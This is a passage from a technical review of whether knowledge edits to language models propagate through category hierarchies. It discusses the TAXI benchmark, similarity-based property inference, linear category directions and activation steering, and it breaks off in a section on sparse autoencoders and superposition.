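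## Moving an instance to another category

The reverse test moves one member to another category and leaves the categories themselves unchanged. After an edit such as "a cobra is a dog", the model should answer that cobras bark if storage is shared, and that they still hiss if it is separate. This test is harder to pass by accident than the Instance Change test of Wang and colleagues, because the model has to give a particular new answer and can't pass by answering "no" more often.

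### Whether the properties follow

Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) ran this test on Llama-2 7B in *TAXI*. They wrote a benchmark by hand, with 41 everyday categories in six groups: animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments. Each category has four members, for a total of 164 "subjects", and the categories have 183 distinct properties between them. Each of the 976 edits moves one subject to another category in the same group, so a cobra can become a dog or a bee but not a trumpet. The edits include only the subject and its new category, and the properties appear only in the test questions.

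Three of the scores matter here:

- **Edit success** is how often the model prefers the new category when it completes a prompt such as "A cobra is a type of".
- **Consistency** is the share of correct answers about properties that the new category has and the old one lacks. These answers should change.
- **Invariance** is the share of correct answers about properties that both categories have. These answers should stay the same.

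Every question has a fixed set of possible answers: the right one, the one that fits the old category, and two to four others chosen at random. The model gets the question right if it gives the right answer the highest probability. Guessing would score about 0.25.

Powell and colleagues compared fine-tuning, ROME and an in-context edit, which puts a line such as "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog" before the question. They also gave the questions to 19 people.

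| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context edit | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Invariance | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The fine-tuning results come closest to what separate storage predicts. After fine-tuning, the model named the new category almost every time, but its answers about the properties that should have changed were no better than guesses. But ROME did much better on the same model, as it did with new definitions, so storage alone can't explain the fine-tuning results.

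The unedited model scored below chance because it had learned the animals' properties and tended to choose the old one. An edit that only erased what it had learned about cobras would therefore raise consistency from 0.14 to about 0.25. An edit that made it avoid the old property and choose at random among the others would raise consistency to about a third at most. ROME and the in-context edit both scored higher than that. Since the edits never mentioned barking or fur, the model must have used an existing link between dogs and these properties. This is better evidence for shared storage than any result from the experiments with new definitions.

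The 22 per cent of ROME's edits that failed to change the category also lower its score. If the model answered property questions after those edits as it did before editing, consistency after the successful edits would be (0.43 − 0.22 × 0.14) / 0.78, or about 0.51. Some failures may come from the part of ROME's loss that works against changes of category.

### From cobra to dog

The published property lists show what one edit should do:

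| | Snake | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | hatches from an egg | born in a litter |
| Covering | scales | fur |
| Legs | none | four |
| Movement | slithers | walks |
| Sound | hisses | barks |
| Life with people | wild, people avoid it | domesticated, kept as a pet |
| No counterpart in the snake list | | likes to fetch, baby is a puppy, is a mammal |

The two lists have nothing in common, so all ten dog properties count towards consistency. If this edit were average for ROME, the model would get about four of the ten right. For example, it might output that a cobra barks and has fur but still slithers.

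The average doesn't show whether this kind of mixture is typical, though. A consistency of 0.43 could mean that most edits change some of the properties, or that some edits change nearly all of them and others change none. In the second case, the model would be treating the category as a unit whenever the edit worked. Scores for individual edits would help distinguish the two cases.

Moving a Siamese cat to "dog" is a smaller change. Six of the dog properties are also on the cat list: it is born in a litter, has fur, has four legs, walks, is domesticated and lives as a pet. Only barking, fetching, having puppies and being a mammal are left to test consistency, and the cat list omits "is a mammal" by mistake. The formula would therefore give a model credit for changing something that was already true of the Siamese. This probably has little effect on the overall scores, but it shows how much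 the result depends on which properties the researchers listed.

High invariance is also weak evidence of a successful edit, because a Siamese has fur whether the model treats it as a cat or as a dog, so both the old knowledge and the new support the right answer. Invariance doesn't measure whether facts outside the edit survived. TAXI has no questions about where cobras live or whether they are venomous, and it doesn't check whether the model now treats pythons as dogs too. Results on RippleEdits, a benchmark of edits to ordinary facts, suggest that such questions would be useful. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that typical editors updated about 63 per cent of the facts that should have changed with an edit, and spoiled about 65 per cent of those that should have stayed the same.

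### Familiar and rare subjects

Each category has two familiar subjects, such as the Labrador and the Chihuahua, and two rarer ones, such as the Pekingese and the Bichon Frise. The familiar names appear about ten times as often in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. Consistency was 0.40 for familiar subjects and 0.45 for rarer ones with ROME, 0.22 and 0.25 with fine-tuning, and 0.47 and 0.48 with the in-context edit.

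Powell and colleagues conclude that rare subjects are easier to edit. That would make sense if a model has learned "Labradors like to fetch" as a separate fact but has to infer the same about a Bichon Frise from the fact that it is a dog. But the difference is small, and the unedited model already had a two-point gap in the same direction (0.13 against 0.15), which leaves three points that could be due to ROME. The rare subjects may also not be rare enough. Trillions of words of training data include plenty about the Pekingese, so a fairer test would use breeds that appear in only a handful of documents.

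### What the question format allows

The test only ranks a few given answers, so it may not show how the model would answer freely. A question counts as fully correct even if the model rates "barks" only slightly more likely than "hisses", "moos" and "chirps". The in-context edit has another possible advantage, because the word "dog" is in the prompt and could make "barks" more likely whatever animal the question is about. Even so, the model got more than half of these questions wrong.

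Reversed questions show the problem more clearly. When Powell and colleagues asked for the subject instead, as in "One type of cow is a", edit success fell to 0.05 with fine-tuning and 0.10 with ROME. This fits the one-way effect of ROME's edits. The in-context edit scored 1.00 on every reversed measure, which is better than people did on the ordinary questions. Powell and colleagues suspect that the model was just repeating the name from the prompt, which seems right.

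### Whether "imagine" is the same task

People scored higher than the models, at 0.86, but they had instructions to imagine the subject inheriting the properties of its new category, with the example of a parrot that is a kind of fish and so has scales and swims. The model with the in-context edit had to guess this rule from the word "imagine" alone, and the models with edited weights had no instruction at all. The human result shows that people can answer the questions once they know the rule, but not that they would revise their beliefs this way if they came across the claim in a book.

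A person who read in a reliable source that cobras are dogs might well not conclude that cobras bark. They could decide that "cobra" is also the name of a breed, that snakes are more closely related to dogs than anyone had thought, or that the source had made a mistake. Only the first interpretation implies that a cobra barks. Similarly, when biologists decided that whales were mammals and not fish, nobody concluded that whales must have legs.

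Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this is a general difficulty. An edit is usually a single sentence with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation, and that sentence could be true in many different worlds. They also doubt that a few steps of training on the sentence would trigger any process for revising beliefs, since the model's earlier training never required it to revise anything. Even if a model had such a process, the right result would be hard to determine. For example, learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but it is unclear by how much.

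To avoid this problem, they trained a language model from scratch on text about an artificial world in which some properties made others more likely. For example, a person's place of birth affected their likely citizenship. They could then calculate exactly how much each probability should change after an edit. The model's probabilities consistently differed from the calculated ones. So edits can fail to propagate even when the right answer is known, and TAXI's low scores are unlikely to come only from unclear instructions.

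An editor could also supply the missing context, as Slocum and colleagues did for their false facts. For example, a description could explain that cobras are a breed of dog with fur and four legs. This would remove the ambiguity, but it would also teach the model the properties that, in this test, it is supposed to inherit from the dog category.

### Taxonomy and similarity in unedited models

TAXI assumes that every member of a category should inherit the category's properties equally, but people don't always reason that way. In experiments by the psychologist Steven Sloman in 1998, people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds. Sloman suggested that people might be comparing the animals with one another instead of consulting a stored taxonomy.

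Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested which of these explanations fits language models. They asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?", using an invented property so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. Half of their 4,032 noun pairs consisted of a category and one of its members. In the other half, the second noun was a non-member that the researchers chose to be either very similar to the category or very different from it, such as a bee or a cabinet for "bird".

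They measured similarity in two ways. One used vectors for word senses, which reflect the contexts that words appear in. The other used SPoSE, which is based on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects.

Four models from 2023 and 2024, with between two and nine billion parameters, answered "yes" for members of a category and "no" for non-members in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. The probability of "yes" also rose with similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 for SPoSE similarity and 0.26 to 0.42 for the other measure. Part of this correlation would appear even in a model that used only the taxonomy, because members of a category tend to resemble it. But the models were also more likely to answer "yes" for similar members than for dissimilar ones, which the taxonomy alone can't explain.

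The researchers then looked for the place where a model works out that a robin is a kind of bird. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns to rotate an activation vector so that a few of the rotated coordinates carry the information of interest. To test those coordinates, one runs the model on two questions:

1. The first question is about birds and robins, and the model answers yes.
2. The second is about birds and orchids, and the model would normally answer no.
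3. During the second run, one replaces the chosen coordinates with those from the first and leaves everything else alone.

If the coordinates encode "the second noun is a kind of the first", swapping them should change the answer to yes. The swaps worked best in the middle layers, around the last token of the second noun. They worked less well when the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary words, so the method was not simply learning to produce any answer they wanted.

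The important test used only difficult pairs: members that don't resemble their category, and non-members that do. If the coordinates carried membership and nothing else, the swaps should have worked as well as before. This table gives the results for SPoSE similarity, in per cent:

| Model | Questions answered correctly without a swap | Swaps that worked, all kinds of pairs | Swaps that worked, difficult pairs |
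|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79 | 80 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 83 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 80 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 85 | 67 |

The drop was only three to five points with the word-sense measure. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in these activations, which may slightly overstate the result. For all kinds of pairs, the swaps worked about as often as the models answered correctly without a swap, so part of the drop on difficult pairs probably reflects mistakes the models make anyway. But those mistakes also suggest that similarity affects the answer. The results clearly show that the models don't rely on category membership alone.

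This experiment tests how a model passes on a property stated in the prompt, and a model might recall "dogs bark" from its weights in some other way. Still, the experiment shows that a model doesn't need to use a category's entry to behave as if it did. If Labradors and Pekingese have similar activations, the same weights can produce "barks" for both. A model doesn't even need training on the category's name, since *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studies the same kind of inference in models whose training text never states the categories.

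### Why similarity would leave an edit half finished

Suppose a model's support for a property has two parts. An instance gets 2 points if it belongs to the category, plus 3 times its similarity to the category on a scale from 0 to 1. These invented numbers illustrate the effect of an edit that changes membership but not similarity.

| | Similarity to old category | Similarity to "dog" | Support for old sound after the edit | Support for "barks" after the edit |
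|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobra | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Siamese | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

Before the edit, the cobra's support was 4.7 for "hisses" and 0.6 for "barks". The edit nearly closes this gap, but "hisses" still has slightly more support. For the Siamese, which was already more like a dog, the model now answers "barks". The cobra's two totals are now so close that small differences between properties would decide each answer. If the model associates cobras more strongly with slithering than with scales, it could answer that the cobra has fur but still slithers.

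On this account, the model uses the category along with everything else it has learned about the cobra, so we should expect partial propagation even if the model doesn't store every property separately. Properties should also propagate more completely when the old and new categories are alike. Powell and colleagues found similar consistency in all six groups but did not compare moves between similar and dissimilar categories within a group, so their published scores can't test this prediction.

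Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, edited 198 statements about category membership, reclassifying British Shorthairs as dogs, for example, and cats as plants. The less probable a new statement was under the model before the edit, the less probable it usually was afterwards. In GPT-2 Large this correlation was 0.89 for fine-tuning but 0.17 for ROME, and in GPT-J it was close to zero for both ROME and MEMIT. An edit can therefore be weaker when the new category is further from the old one, although a strong enough editing method can overcome this. The study did not test whether the instances also inherited properties of their new category, such as leaves for a cat reclassified as a plant.

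The kind of property may matter too. "Dogs bark" is a generic statement, so it is true even though some dogs never bark. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) tested such statements on ten models that take both images and text. At least two passed the preliminary tests, and those two extended a new property to a particular bear most readily after "all bears", less readily after plain "bears", and least after "some bears". Children and adults show the same order. If a model treats "dogs bark" as a rule with exceptions, a cobra reclassified as a dog could easily be one of them. Properties that hold for every member, such as being a mammal, would make a stricter test.

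### Later tests

Competition from old knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because models also have trouble when there is no old knowledge. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, invented a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names and taught it to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. For some categories, they gave only the parent category, and the model had to infer the rest. These inferences remained very hard after fine-tuning, and putting the documents in the prompt helped only slightly. With documents in the prompt, the model did much better on ordinary syllogisms (gruds are abmes, abmes are rony, so gruds are rony), where the documents contained more facts about the category. Those extra facts may have offered clues that let the model skip the chain of reasoning. The nonsense words may also have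 made everything harder than it would be with real animals.

Models reason less accurately when a premise contradicts what they already know, and this includes more capable models. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 premises about causes and asked what followed. Accuracy was close to or above 90 per cent when the premise agreed with what the models knew, but near the 50 per cent expected from guessing when it contradicted them. One contradictory premise was that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the models were asked whether rain then helps cacti to grow. These are causal questions, some of them debatable, and they don't show how the same models would handle the premise that a cobra is a dog.

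Another approach is to edit general and particular statements together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConKE*, used a second model to find implausible commonsense statements in a model's output. For each fact they wanted to correct, GPT-4o wrote a more abstract version and then new concrete examples of it, about 160,000 statements in all. They inserted these into four models, including Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, using ROME, MEMIT or GRACE, which keeps edits in an external store. The edited models gave more plausible answers and did better on five commonsense tests.

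Zhang and colleagues also found that MEMIT worked better with the abstract statements and examples than without them. But these additions gave the model both more facts and more general ones, and either could explain the gain. The researchers did not move an instance to another category and then ask about properties that the edit left out. The concrete examples may have taught the model things that it would otherwise have had to infer from the category, as may the memberships that RelEdit's researchers inserted alongside a new definition.

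Some interventions change more than the relation they target. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes changes to activations that move a place to a new country and also change its continent. For edits to weights, however, the evidence on inherited properties still comes mainly from Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model. Nobody appears to have published TAXI results for newer models or for editors such as AlphaEdit.

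Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how a weight edit affects the coordinates that their method finds. After moving the cobra, an experimenter could ask the model whether cobras are daxable given that dogs are. If it answered yes but still answered that cobras hiss, the edit would have changed the cobra's category, and the answer about hissing would have to come from what the model stores about cobras in particular.

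## Categories as directions in a model's activations

To check whether an edit has moved the cobra into the category "dog", an experimenter has to know how activations represent a category. The most widely used answer is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely to produce words that express the concept. "Concept" is meant broadly here and includes things like a person's sex or a text's language. In the classic example, the step from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman" points in roughly the same direction as the step from "king" to "queen".

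If the hypothesis also holds for categories, the angles between directions should show how a category relates to its subcategories. An experimenter could also move an instance to another category by adding a vector to its activation, without editing any weights.

### Separable concepts and right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, work out the hypothesis for the last step of a model, in which it turns its final activation a into a probability for every token. Each token y has a fixed output vector u(y), and

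P(y | text) is proportional to exp(a · u(y))

Adding a vector v to the activation therefore changes the score of each token y by v · u(y). The vector v counts as the direction for "French" only if adding it makes French words more likely without changing the odds of anything unrelated to language, such as "king" against "queen".

Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without affecting the distribution of the other. Language and sex are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. "Animal" and "mammal" are not separable, because a word for a mammal is always a word for an animal. Separability concerns what a text can express, so it doesn't show whether the weights store two concepts separately.

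Causally separable concepts should have directions at right angles, but the size of an angle depends on how one measures it. Park and colleagues first whiten the output vectors:

g(y) = Cov(u)^(−1/2) (u(y) − mean of u)

Whitening shrinks the directions in which output vectors vary most, much as the term C⁻¹ in ROME discounts directions that all keys share. Suppose the output vectors have a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Whitening halves their first coordinate, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal.

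### A parent category and its children

For categories within categories, Park and colleagues also require that changing the parent not affect the odds among its children. For example, making the next word more likely to be an animal should not favour birds over mammals. They prove that if such vectors exist, the parent's vector is orthogonal to the difference between any two of its children's vectors, and to the difference between a child's vector and the parent's.

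Both conditions hold, for example, if the vector for "animal" is (1, 1), the vector for "mammal" is (2, 0) and the vector for "bird" is (0, 2).

- bird − mammal = (−2, 2), and its inner product with "animal" is −2 + 2 = 0.
- mammal − animal = (1, −1), and its inner product with "animal" is 1 − 1 = 0.

Suppose the output vectors are (2, 0) for "dog", (0, 2) for "sparrow" and (0, 0) for "table". Adding the animal vector to the final activation raises the scores of "dog" and "sparrow" by 2 each and leaves the score of "table" unchanged. Both animal words become about 7.4 times as likely relative to "table", while their odds relative to each other stay the same.

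The vector for "mammal" consists of the whole "animal" vector plus a part that sets mammals apart. The two vectors have an inner product of 2, so they are not orthogonal. Such overlap could make it hard for a sparse autoencoder to find a separate feature for each category.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They used 593 noun categories with at least 50 words each in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-2B, and estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. The remaining members scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0. Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

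They then added the plant-to-animal direction to the final activation. The scores of animal words rose by 5.13 on average relative to plant words, while those of reptile words changed by −0.06 relative to mammal words. The second figure varied widely between individual pairs of words. Its standard deviation was 1.22, and a change of that size multiplies the odds of one word relative to the other by 3.4. The change in score depends only on the inner product of the two vectors and is the same for every text, so the test only repeats the measurement of the geometry. It gives no evidence about how the model uses categories in earlier layers.

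### Whether made-up categories look the same

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues that whitening and high dimension produce most of this geometry by themselves. Its example is a model with six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions, in which whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal. A made-up category, "blegg", then contains a, b and c, each treated as its own subcategory.

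If the vector for "blegg" is the average of its tokens, (a + b + c)/3, then its inner products with a − b and with a − blegg are both 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The article uses the sum of the tokens, for which the second product is not zero, but Park and colleagues' definition requires the average. The invented hierarchy therefore passes both tests even though it is meaningless.

Gemma-2B represents its 256,000 tokens as vectors with 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all orthogonal. But random vectors with that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, with cosines that typically differ from zero by about 0.02. The article shows similar plots for nonsense categories, for "joy" and "sadness", and for output vectors filled with random numbers.

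In a comment on the article, Park replied that the emotion plot did not include an estimated vector for "joy". When Park estimated one from the same words, its cosine with "sadness" was 0.22, which is far from orthogonal for a space of this size. Park also pointed to new controls in the second version of the paper. When the researchers replaced each parent with a random category, the cosines moved far from zero.

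This control answers the objection that vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal by chance, at least for the relation between child and parent. That relation requires the child's vector to contain the parent's. If the two vectors were unrelated and equal in length, the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference (child minus parent) would be about −0.71 instead of 0.

The "blegg" example raises a different problem, because a child category's words are all among its parent's words. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, destroying their meaning but keeping the word lists, the orthogonality remained. They therefore estimated each category from its own random 70 per cent of words, so that a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The shuffled vectors then lost the orthogonality, with cosines of around −0.2, while the real ones kept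 it. The words in a category must therefore share something that doesn't depend on which of them are sampled. The relation between siblings is weaker evidence, since it only requires an inner product of zero, which unrelated vectors nearly have.

What the words share may simply be the company they keep in text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet also tend to occur near each other. In their theory, the inner product of two word vectors depends only on the number of steps d between the words in the hierarchy. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted formula is

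inner product = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

"Bird" and "fish" are each one step from "animal", so "animal" has the same inner product, 0.57, with both. Its inner product with the difference between them is therefore zero, which means "animal" is at a right angle to that difference. Nava and Wyart applied Park and colleagues' test of child and parent to vectors built from such a formula and found cosines close to zero, much as in Gemma.

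The theory also predicts that the largest differences among the vectors separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, and that smaller differences separate narrower groups, such as birds and fish. Nava and Wyart found this pattern in Gemma 2B and in word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on which words occur together. Word2vec has no layers that could look up a category, so the pattern alone isn't enough to show that a model looks up categories.

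Their theory doesn't cover the training of transformers or ambiguous words. It also doesn't rule out that a model uses the geometry once training has produced it. But a model that stored every membership and property separately could have the same angles between its output vectors, so the angles can't show whether storage is shared or separate.

### Where languages overlap

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, account for the objection about high dimension by focusing on the exceptions to orthogonality. They studied all 28 pairs of eight European languages in three models with four to eight billion parameters. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of words and their translations.

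Most directions between two languages were nearly orthogonal to each other when they had no language in common. The exceptions followed linguistic similarity. In Qwen3-4B, for example, French and Spanish texts also differed along the direction from Italian to Portuguese. Directions involving German overlapped with a direction for capital letters, presumably because German capitalises its nouns. Chance wouldn't produce this pattern in a high-dimensional space.

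The four Germanic languages roughly formed the corners of a pyramid, which was roughly orthogonal to a direction for the whole family. Park and colleagues' theory predicts this for categories that share a parent category, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that random categories form such shapes too. The overlaps between directions are more informative than the shapes. If the directions for "publisher" and "printer" overlapped in the same way, pushing an activation towards one would also push it towards the other.

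Adding a language direction shifted the odds between a word and its translation as expected, but it gave only limited control over the language of the text the models generated.

### From an instance to its category

Park and colleagues' method applies only to output vectors and to words that are single tokens. "Victoria University Press" has several tokens, and a model has to work out what the name refers to in earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Masaki Sakata and colleagues, looks for category directions there with a method called Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE). Its steps are as follows, using "Tokyo is part of Japan" as the example:

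1. Record s, the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in a middle layer, and o, the average activation over the tokens of "Japan" in a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, these are layers 12 and 21.
2. Calculate how much a small change in each number in s would change each number in o. These derivatives form a matrix. Averaging it over eight examples gives W, and with an offset b the model's computation is approximately o = Ws + b.
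3. Invert the map. An exact inverse would greatly amplify anything that W almost ignores, so the researchers keep only the k strongest components of W and invert those. The result is the low-rank inverse W†.
4. For every example of a category c, calculate W†(o − b). Average the results and scale the average to length 1. This is the category's direction, v_c.

The map runs from child to parent, but the inverse brings the direction back to where the model represents the child. To read off an instance's category, one takes its activation and chooses the category whose direction has the largest inner product with it. To move the instance from category c to category c′, one changes the activation h at the last token of its name in every layer:

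h ← h + β‖h‖(v_c′ − v_c)

For Llama 3.1 8B, β is 0.085. If the two directions are orthogonal, each step changes the activation by about 12 per cent of its length, although the changes build up from layer to layer. The researchers count the intervention as a success if the model then gives c′ a higher probability than c.

Sakata and colleagues tested four models on hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They fitted the map on some branches of a hierarchy and tested it on others. For places, they fitted it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested it on Asia and Africa. They kept only memberships that the model got right in a multiple-choice test.

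### Reading and steering

The table gives averages over the five domains, as proportions.

| Model | Category read correctly | Steering succeeded | Steering with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.0034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.0014 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.0012 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.0136 |

The random changes were as large as the real ones, so the direction must account for nearly all the success. The map also matters. When the researchers just averaged the activations of known members to get a category's direction in Llama 3.1 8B, they read 40% of the categories correctly and steered 16% of the instances.

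The criterion for steering is lenient, since the new category only has to rank above the old one. In one set of edits, which changed a direct parent but none of the higher ones, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the new parent first among all the options in 31 per cent of cases, up from 1 per cent without the intervention. The directions also sometimes affect members of other categories. When the researchers applied a change such as France to Germany to a member of a third category, the model got 21 per cent of these answers wrong, although it had answered all of them correctly before.

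Steering worked mostly through the early layers. Changing only layers 1 to 10 in Llama 3.1 8B gave a success rate of 0.40, compared with 0.04 for layers 12 to 21. This agrees with Hochman and colleagues' finding that the same model has usually finished processing a name by about layer 5. Changing the activations at the name after that point therefore has little effect.

Sakata and colleagues also varied k, the number of components they kept. In Llama 3.1 8B, both reading and steering worked best with roughly 150 to 250 components, out of 4,096 dimensions. These components have to cover the directions for all the categories at one level of a domain, so k doesn't measure how many dimensions a single category needs.

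The directions steer well only within their own domain. A map fitted on one domain could often still identify the right category in another, but steering with it was much less successful and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. A single map fitted on all five domains did better, scoring 0.66 for identifying categories and 0.36 for steering, though separate maps for each domain raised the steering score to 0.51. Llama 3.1 8B therefore doesn't seem to have a single "is a" mechanism that a linear map can capture and that works equally well for cities, athletes and companies.

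The researchers report that the category directions nevertheless form similar shapes in all five domains, using a method that compares how sets of points cluster and form loops. They compared these shapes with those of random vectors and of unprocessed activations for nouns from ordinary texts. Part of the similarity could come from the processing, since only the category directions had gone through a fitted map and averaging.

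### Readable but hard to steer

In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could read the right category from the activations for 76% of organisms, but shifting the activations along the category's direction changed the model's answer for only 12% of them. For people, the figures were 82% and 28%. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar mismatch with their truthfulness probe.

One explanation is that the model doesn't use this information and gets its answer from another part of the activation. Another is that LHE finds a slightly wrong direction. A direction only has to score higher than its competitors to identify a category, and it can do so even if it contains little of what later layers respond to.

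The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. The figures above come from multiple-choice questions, which list the possible categories. In Qwen3 14B, no method moved more than 15 per cent of organisms with these questions, but one of the simpler methods moved 54 per cent with plain prompts of the form "X is a Y". The way the model stores organisms therefore can't fully explain the low multiple-choice figure.

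The training that turns a model into a chat assistant also weakens steering more than reading. In the two Llama models, it lowered steering success by 0.07 and 0.10, compared with 0.05 and 0.04 for reading.

### Changing only the direct parent

Sakata and colleagues also tested whether changing a place's country changes the model's answers about its region and continent. They subtracted the direction for Japan from the activation at "Tokyo", added the direction for France, and asked for the country, region and continent in separate prompts. If the edit is consistent with the hierarchy, the answers should become France, Western Europe and Europe. If they add the direction for China instead, only the country should change, because Japan and China are both in Eastern Asia.

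These are the results for 361 places in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Location of the new country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same region | 0.42 changed | 0.85 preserved | 0.85 preserved |
| Another region on the same continent | 0.32 changed | 0.55 changed | 0.85 preserved |
| Another continent | 0.30 changed | 0.56 changed | 0.63 changed |

In one successful case, the researchers changed the model's location for Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia, although the edit used only the directions for the two countries.

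The changed answers are better evidence than the preserved ones, because the changes almost never occurred without an intervention, while even an intervention with no effect would preserve answers. The simple averaging method preserved slightly more answers, at 0.86 to 0.87, but changed far fewer of those that should have changed.

Oddly, though, the continent changed about twice as often as the country in the bottom row. For at least a third of the places, the model must have ranked the new continent above the old one while still ranking the old country above the new one, so it can't have inferred the continent from the new country.

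Park and colleagues' geometry suggests why. If the direction for France contains a general European part, and the one for Japan an Asian part, then exchanging the two changes the continent as part of the edit, rather than as a consequence of it. Exchanging Japan for China leaves the continent the same because the Asian part they share cancels out. An experimenter could test this by removing what European countries have in common from the direction for France, and what Asian countries have in common from the direction for Japan, then checking whether exchanging the two still changes the continent.

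Results varied across the other domains. When two levels had to change in Llama 3.1 8B, the direct parent changed for 84% of organisms and the level above it changed for 98%. For people, the figures were 4% and 71%, though the sample included only 28 people. For research topics, no direct parent changed in this condition.

Across all five domains, 1,400 of the 4,035 required changes succeeded. In 83 per cent of the failures, the original answer still ranked highest, so the intervention was usually too weak rather than misdirected. Changes were slightly more successful for better-known instances and parents, with a correlation of 0.22. Powell and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction in their weight edits.

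Sakata and colleagues scored each level separately, so they don't claim that the intervention rewrites the whole chain for any one place. They also don't claim that the change passes step by step from country to region to continent. They leave open whether models represent hierarchies partly in non-linear ways, and they say that the interventions work better in some domains and models than in others. In their hierarchies, every member has exactly one parent, whereas a real firm can be both a publisher and a bookseller.

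### A country that several answers use

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence of an intermediate step. The researchers gave Gemma-2-27B prompts such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai,". The correct continuation is "Beijing", the capital of the country Shanghai is in, but the prompt never mentions a country.

They then copied the output of two attention heads in one layer from one prompt into another. The source prompt might pair universities with telephone codes and end with a Swiss university, while the receiving prompt paired cities with capitals. The model should favour the Swiss telephone code if the heads carried the finished answer, and Bern if they carried the country.

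The heads carried information identifying the country. With the intervention, the country's capital was among the model's ten most likely answers in at least 73 per cent of cases and the most likely in more than 40 per cent. Without it, the capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The same mechanism was much weaker and noisier in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

This is close to what we would expect from shared storage when an instance moves to another category. The model combines one representation of Switzerland with the attribute named in the prompt, so it can produce the capital without a separate edit. But "its capital is Bern" is a fact about one particular country. Testing whether "dog" works the same way for barking and fur would require the same experiment with general properties.

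### One instance, one forward pass

All these interventions act during a single forward pass, which is one run of the model over a prompt, and they leave the weights unchanged. Making the model treat Tokyo as a city in France, for example, changes the activation at that one name. The model still treats Osaka as a city in Japan, and on the next prompt it treats Tokyo as one again too.

A redefinition of "publisher" in the weights would have to apply to every press at once, in all later prompts. Someone could imitate this by adding the same vector to the activation of every press that no longer qualifies, while leaving Boosey & Hawkes unchanged. But they would first have to decide which presses no longer qualify, which the model was supposed to do using the new definition.

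## Whether sparse autoencoders find one feature per concept

Sakata and colleagues had to choose a category and collect examples of it before they could find its direction. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from activations alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each one represents. They hope each direction will correspond to a single concept, which they could then read or change without affecting the others. If one direction represented "publisher", for example, they could check whether it was active when a model processed "Victoria University Press", and turn it down to see what else changed.

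### More features than dimensions

A feature can be anything from a word's first letter to its category, and a model seems to represent far more features than its activations have dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the directions for different features are only roughly at right angles, so many more of them fit into the same space. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

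Superposition works only if few features are active at once. Suppose three features have directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first feature is active, the activation's inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative numbers to zero correctly leaves only the first feature. But if all three features are equally active, their vectors add up to zero and the information is lost.

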